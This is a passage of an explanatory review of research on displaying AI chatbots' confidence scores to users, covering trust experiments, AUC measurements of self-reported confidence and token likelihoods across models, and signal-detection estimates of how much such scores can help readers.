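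Lower trust in percentages is also not a defect in itself, since half of the replies were wrong.

The source icons had no connection to correctness either, and people couldn't open them because the reply was a screenshot. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Citations increased trust even when they were random, although people who checked them reported less trust.

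Warren and colleagues also asked participants whether the chatbot provided enough information to evaluate its reply. The average rating was 3.43 out of 5 among people shown high confidence and 3.39 among people shown low confidence, which was not a significant difference. Replies with source icons and a sentence about confidence had the highest average, 3.50. This fits the interviews, where people often took a score as a reason to look at the evidence and wanted sources with it.

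### After the truth came out

On the next screen, people learned whether the reply had been right and rated the chatbot again. Among those who had seen high or low confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right reply and fell by 1.42 points after a wrong one. The type of display no longer had a significant effect on trust or overall impression, nor did it significantly affect whether people would use or recommend the chatbot. Willingness to use it averaged 3.58 out of 5 after a right reply and 1.76 after a wrong one.

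The interviewees had predicted that a wrong answer with a high confidence score would be especially damaging. When asked to imagine one, a 17-year-old said, "I would probably not use AI again". They thought a low score on a right answer would only be confusing.

Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence, versus 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. The effect also depended significantly on whether the reply was right. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors reduce trust more than hesitant right answers do, and suggest that developers may do better to display cautious scores.

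However, a larger fall doesn't have to mean less trust at the end. If the high score had raised initial trust by 0.15 points and learning the truth removed this advantage, trust would fall by 0.15 points more than in the low-score group, and both groups would finish at the same level. Testing whether confident errors do lasting damage would require comparing the final trust of people who saw a wrong reply at 85% with that of people who saw it at 30%. The published analysis by confidence level compares only the changes in trust.

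A confident error would also be expected to lower trust more than a hesitant right answer, since a right answer normally raises trust. The results after the reveal depend on someone telling the user the correct answer. A chatbot user who follows wrong advice about a snake plant may not find out for weeks, and may not realize even then that the advice was at fault.

### What a single rating can't show

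Participants saw a screenshot of only one reply, so those shown a score had nothing to compare it with. They couldn't tell whether 85% was high for this chatbot or whether it gave 95% to nearly every answer. In ordinary use, people would see both high and low scores and could learn the difference, and 30% might stand out much more after a series of high scores. Participants also couldn't learn whether the scores were reliable, which matters because the betting game showed that a run of misleading scores can reduce trust in later, reliable ones.

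Because each person gave only one rating, the researchers also couldn't measure how well any individual separated right replies from wrong ones and could only compare groups. People's ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9, six times the effect of the score. The large sample let the researchers detect such a small effect, but it doesn't make the effect more important.

The other main limitation is that people rated the chatbot instead of deciding what to do. Warren and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it may explain the small effects, since people had little reason to study a reply they would never use. The same rating can also lead to different decisions, since someone who considers the dose of labetalol "mostly accurate" may still call a pharmacist but will probably just follow the plant advice if they rate it the same way.

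The most important thing the experiment did not measure is whether participants checked the answers. One interviewee wanted a score to indicate "how much research I should put in myself". But the experiment had no search panel, and the source icons did not open any sources, so it could not show whether a score helped people decide how much to check.

### Certainty percentages in fact-checking

A smaller experiment by some of the same researchers did ask people to make decisions. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, such as one that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. Each claim came with a verdict of true or false from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, and a percentage for the model's certainty. People could open two pieces of evidence before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research. Sun's doctoral thesis,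 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), also reports the experiment, with some further analysis.

| Verdicts | Certainty shown | Share of the time people used them |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76%, 67%, 35%, 31% | 73.4% |
| Wrong | 78%, 73%, 49%, 29% | 35.7% |
| Certainty above 50% | 67–78% | 62.6% |
| Certainty below 50% | 29–49% | 46.5% |

The researchers chose the claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. For these eight claims, the certainty score has an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. People still used right verdicts far more often than wrong ones, a gap of 38 points, so they must have relied on something else, mostly the evidence. They said they had used the evidence in 68% of decisions, compared with 31% for the certainty score. Nearly two thirds opened both pieces of evidence for every claim.

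People used verdicts with high certainty 16 points more often than those with low certainty. This looks like a larger response than in the chatbot experiment, but each claim always appeared with the same percentage. The difference may therefore come partly from the claims themselves, for example if the evidence for the four high-certainty verdicts looked more convincing. The chatbot experiment avoided this problem by showing the same reply with different scores. The fact-checking experiment also had no condition without a score, since even the group without explanations saw the verdict and its percentage.

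Sun acknowledges that calling everything above 50% "high" is arbitrary, because people differ in what they consider certain. It is also unclear whether 50% meant what participants were likely to think it meant. The instructions described the score as the system's confidence that its verdict was correct. But the researchers based it on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible verdicts (true, false or not enough information). One common way to turn entropy into a percentage is

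certainty = 1 − entropy / log 3

where log 3 is the entropy when all three verdicts are equally likely. Suppose the model gives "false" a probability of 75%, "true" 20% and "not enough information" 5%. The entropy is 0.69 and log 3 is 1.10, so the formula gives a certainty of 37%. A participant who took that as the probability of being right would think the verdict was probably wrong, when the model had given it a probability of 75%.

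## How much current models' scores could tell a reader

In the fact-checking experiment, the certainty scores were no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so even a reader who followed them perfectly would have gained nothing. The most a reader can gain from any such score depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, so for chatbots we need to know how well recent models' scores do this.

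### Self-reported confidence

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) has the broadest recent measurements, covering 33 models and 1,500 MMLU questions. In March and April 2026, each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | AUC of self-reported confidence |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.806 |
| GPT-oss-120B (OpenAI, open) | 0.800 |
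| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.765 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.649 |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google, small and open) | 0.498 |

These are the highest and lowest of the 33 values and some in between. They are fairly rough for the best models, which make few errors. Opus 4.6 got 95% of its answers right, so its AUC depends on at most about 75 wrong answers and could easily be off by 0.05.

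A small technical fault can also greatly change the result. In the first version of the dataset, GPT-oss-120B had an AUC of 0.530. The program that read the models' output had failed to find a confidence score in 980 of that model's 1,500 answers and had filled in 50 each time. A chatbot interface with the same fault would show users a meaningless 50% beside those answers.

The AUC also varied by subject. Averaged over all the models, it was 0.750 for applied and professional subjects, but only about 0.66 for natural science and formal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, so a reader who had learned to trust its scores on applied questions would be wrong to trust them on natural science.

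Cacioli also shows that a model's AUC can improve for two reasons. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.771, up from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B, mainly because it stopped making most of the older model's confident errors. On questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was still 91. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 partly by lowering its confidence in errors it still made. Only the second kind of improvement gives a reader more warning of the errors that remain.

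Two smaller tests found similarly wide ranges of AUC. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.919 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.644 for the smaller GPT-5 nano, based on 108 answers each. GPT-5.5 made no errors on these questions, so its AUC is undefined. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), where models graded students' work, the AUC was 0.857 for Claude Haiku and 0.757 for GPT Nano. Gemini Lite's confidence scores stayed near the top of the scale whether its grades were accurate or not.

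For some newer models, only the average confidence is available. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could tell the ages of the writers of certain texts. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, so it was strongly underconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of 64%, so it was well calibrated on average. These averages don't show discrimination, which is whether a model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

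### A clinical example

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) tested self-reported confidence on hospital records. Part of the brain can lose its blood supply some days after an aneurysm bursts and bleeds around the brain. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 Thinking the records of 216 patients at three stages of their treatment. Each time, it estimated the risk of this complication and separately stated its confidence in the estimate.

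Average confidence was 74.0 to 74.6 for correct predictions and 73.0 to 73.1 for incorrect ones, depending on the stage. About a quarter of predictions with confidence of 75 or more were wrong, although predictions with lower confidence were wrong more often.

A score may be useful even if the averages differ by only one point, depending on how much the scores vary. If they were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the AUC would be about 0.56. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it would be 0.64, but few readers would notice the difference between 73% and 74%.

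A doctor would have done better to use the model's risk estimate and ignore its stated confidence. The risk estimate separated patients who developed the complication from those who didn't with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75, about as well as two experienced specialists. It also hardly changed when the researchers repeated the request, while the stated confidence was much less stable.

An earlier study, *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found almost the same pattern on exam questions. The 12 models it tested had an average confidence of 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o had the largest difference, 5.4 points, and its published standard deviations imply an AUC of about 0.60, again assuming normal distributions.

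### Token likelihoods

Kumaran measured self-reported confidence and token likelihoods on the same questions, taken from SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro. SimpleQA has short factual questions, here with four answer options, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten. The token likelihood is the model's probability for the option it chose, after a correction that improves calibration.

| Model | SimpleQA, self-reported | SimpleQA, token | MMLU-Pro, self-reported | MMLU-Pro, token |
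|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The token score did better in all eight comparisons. The difference was largest for Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of the model's self-reported scores were 100. Its token likelihoods contained a lot of information about its errors, but a user who asked the model for its confidence would have seen almost none of it.

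Across all the models and tests, the AUC of self-reported confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting the model's commitment to its answer than for predicting whether the answer was correct. Kumaran then removed the part of the self-reported score that the token likelihoods could account for. In the main version of this analysis, which used verbal ratings, the remainder still predicted commitment, with a median AUC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. So a reader who already had the token likelihoods would learn little from the self-report about whether the answer is true.

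The advantage of token likelihoods may not carry over to models that reason before they answer. On the two hardest tests, Gemini 3 Flash's token likelihoods had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.55, compared with 0.63 and 0.62 for its self-reported confidence. Such a model has usually chosen its answer during its reasoning, so the likelihood of the final answer token reflects little of its uncertainty.

The best results on a large test come from decision models, a new kind of system that chooses among given options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 of them in October 2026 on 1,273 exam questions. Their AUCs ranged from 0.766 to 0.901.

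Models with similar confidence scores could differ in accuracy. Among answers scored 90% or more, a model called JEV had an average score of 98.2% and was right 98.3% of the time. Solar Decide had almost the same average score, 97.9%, but was right only 89.2% of the time. A reader who switched from JEV to Solar Decide would see similar scores on these answers but about six times as many errors.

A good score also doesn't make up for a weaker model. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, the most accurate of the 13, gave 979 answers a score of 90% or more, and 97.3% of those were right. GPT-6.1 Sol, an ordinary language model, got 96.9% of all 1,273 questions right. A reader who accepted every answer from GPT-6.1 Sol would be right about as often as one who accepted only the high-scored answers from Luna Decisions, and would have nearly 300 more answers.

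### Sampling agreement

Fewer recent measurements exist for sampling agreement. The method of Farquhar and colleagues measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. In their review, Yona and colleagues cite an average AUC of 0.79 for this method over 30 combinations of models and tasks. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares all three types of score for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for sampling agreement, 0.21 for self-reported confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "true" when judging its own answer. If about half the answers were right, the AUCs would be roughly 0.68, 0.62 and 0.61. Fifty questions are too few to rank the methods, and self-reported confidence did best on another measure.

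### What good calibration can hide

Yona and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too much attention to calibration. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose scores closely match its success rates. It looks excellent on a calibration chart, but its AUC is only 0.71. Cutting the error rate among accepted answers to 5% would mean rejecting 52% of the right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%, and it would become negligible only at around 0.95.

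None of the scores above reaches 0.95. The newest ones exceed the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in the literature, but on multiple-choice questions, which may be easier to score than free recall of obscure facts. With Luna Decisions, a cut-off of 90% reduces the error rate from about 11% to under 3% but also rejects 16% of the right answers. That could be a reasonable trade-off if a person can handle the rejected cases some other way.

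### The most a reader could gain

A reader can combine the score with their own judgment of the text, and signal detection theory gives an estimate of how good the combination could be. The following calculation is illustrative and doesn't come from any of the experiments.

Suppose that the scores of right answers and of wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and let d′ be the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The difference between a randomly chosen right answer's score and a wrong one's then has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

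AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If two cues are independent among right answers and among wrong ones, a reader who gives each the best possible weight can reach

d′² = d₁² + d₂²

In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people reading GPT-3.5's default explanations had an AUC of 0.589, and the model's internal confidence had an AUC of 0.751. These correspond to d′ values of 0.32 and 0.96. Combining the two gives a d′ of 1.01, or an AUC of about 0.76.

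Nearly all of that comes from the score. Adding the score to the text would raise the reader's AUC by 0.17. The reader's judgement would add only 0.01 to the score's own AUC, so a lay reader would lose very little by ignoring the text and following the number. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording to the model's confidence brought readers' AUC to 0.694, about 60% of the way from 0.589 to this ceiling.

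The next table shows the same calculation for other scores, and for a hypothetical reader who knows the subject better and reaches 0.75 from the text alone.

| Score | Score alone | With a reader at 0.589 | With a reader at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, self-reported | 0.649 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5, token likelihoods | 0.751 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, self-reported | 0.806 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
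| Best of the decision models | 0.901 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

(The scores come from different sets of questions, so the rows are not a ranking of models.)

Even an AUC of 0.76 improves final accuracy less than one might expect. On yes/no questions, if the model is right 70% of the time, an ideal reader using the score would get about 75% right, compared with 70% from simply accepting the model's answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, the score adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, because even most of the low-confidence answers are right.

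The score is much more useful if the reader can check answers. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the reader has time to check 20 answers out of 100. If they chose at random, they would find two of the ten errors on average. If they chose by their impression of the text, they would find about three, and with the score as well, about five. For an accurate model, then, a score mainly helps the reader decide what to check. Several of the experiments were designed in a way that made this impossible.

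### Why the real ceiling is probably lower

The calculation assumes that readers know exactly how informative each cue is, but a real reader who sees "85%" isn't told this and has to guess.

The calculation also assumes normal distributions, which can be far from the truth. The example from Yona and colleagues requires rejecting 52% of the right answers, but normal distributions with the same AUC of 0.71 would require rejecting about 94%. This is because a calibrated score can put many answers near 100%, where hardly any are wrong. So the calculation can estimate AUC roughly, but it is a poor guide to what happens at a strict cut-off.

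Independence is the most doubtful assumption. When a model repeats a popular misconception, its confidence is likely to be high, its explanation is likely to sound convincing, and the reader may well believe the same thing already. The score and the reader then miss the same error, and combining them doesn't help. If r is the correlation between the two cues, measured separately among right answers and among wrong ones, the formula becomes

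d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.33 is enough for the lay reader's judgement to add nothing to the GPT-3.5 score. Correlation can reduce the benefit more for a reader who knows the subject. At 0.5, combining their judgement with the score would give an AUC of 0.78 instead of 0.83.

Kumaran found that two scores from the same model can overlap in this way. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, self-reported confidence had an AUC of 0.61 and the token score 0.74. If the two had been independent, combining them would have given an AUC of 0.76. But they were correlated at 0.51, and once Kumaran removed what they shared, the rest of the self-reported score predicted correctness no better than chance (AUC 0.47). Nobody has reported the same correlation between a model's score and its readers' judgement, though the data from Steyvers and colleagues should allow it.

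### Experiments with much better scores

Two experiments show what people do when researchers design the scores themselves. In the learning experiment by Li and Steyvers, 200 people watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI system's claim about which colour had the most, and judged from its confidence score whether the claim was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful cue, and the system was right half the time.

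The researchers drew the scores so that the means for right and wrong claims were four standard deviations apart on a log-odds scale. Those scores have an AUC above 0.99, and an ideal observer using them would have judged 97% of the claims correctly. With scores like GPT-3.5's, which have an AUC of 0.751, an ideal observer would judge only 68% correctly.

| Scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 |
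|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

With standard scores, people at first accepted 72% of the right claims and 48% of the wrong ones. By the end they accepted 90% and 18%. Widening the gap from 24 points to 72 took dozens of trials, with feedback after each one. Even then, the pooled acceptance rates give a d′ of about 2.2, little more than half the d′ possible from the scores.

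Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who saw them were still right at most 60% of the time. People seem to start out believing that a higher score means a better answer, and many never gave up that belief.

People would probably take longer to learn how to interpret a chatbot's scores. When nearly every high score accompanies a right answer, a few trials are enough to see the pattern. With an AUC of 0.75, the feedback would often contradict the score, and someone could reasonably conclude after ten questions that the scores were meaningless.

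The other experiment shows how much it matters whether confidence matches correctness. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles with five options each. They first answered alone, then saw advice from a scripted AI system and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles and came with a phrase for high, medium or low confidence instead of a percentage.

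For the eight puzzles where confidence was high for right advice or low for wrong advice, the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. For the seven where confidence was low for right advice or high for wrong advice, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The other five had medium confidence. When right advice came with low confidence, most people who had started with a wrong answer kept it. People who had started with the right answer mostly resisted wrong advice, but they followed it more often when it came with high confidence.

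The 18-point difference doesn't measure the benefit of showing confidence, because everyone saw a confidence phrase on every puzzle. It also compares different puzzles, since each puzzle had the same phrase for every participant. Some of the difference would come from the puzzles themselves if the matched set contained more right advice or puzzles on which people were easier to persuade. Over the whole session, high or low confidence matched whether the advice was right on only 8 of 15 puzzles, so people were following a signal barely better than chance.

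Neither experiment used ordinary chatbot answers, which contain text that a reader could weigh against the score. The experiment with dots gave people nothing else to weigh, and the puzzle experiment used scripted advice. The experiments show that people can use a very good score and that a bad one can mislead them, but the scores chatbots can offer fall between the two.
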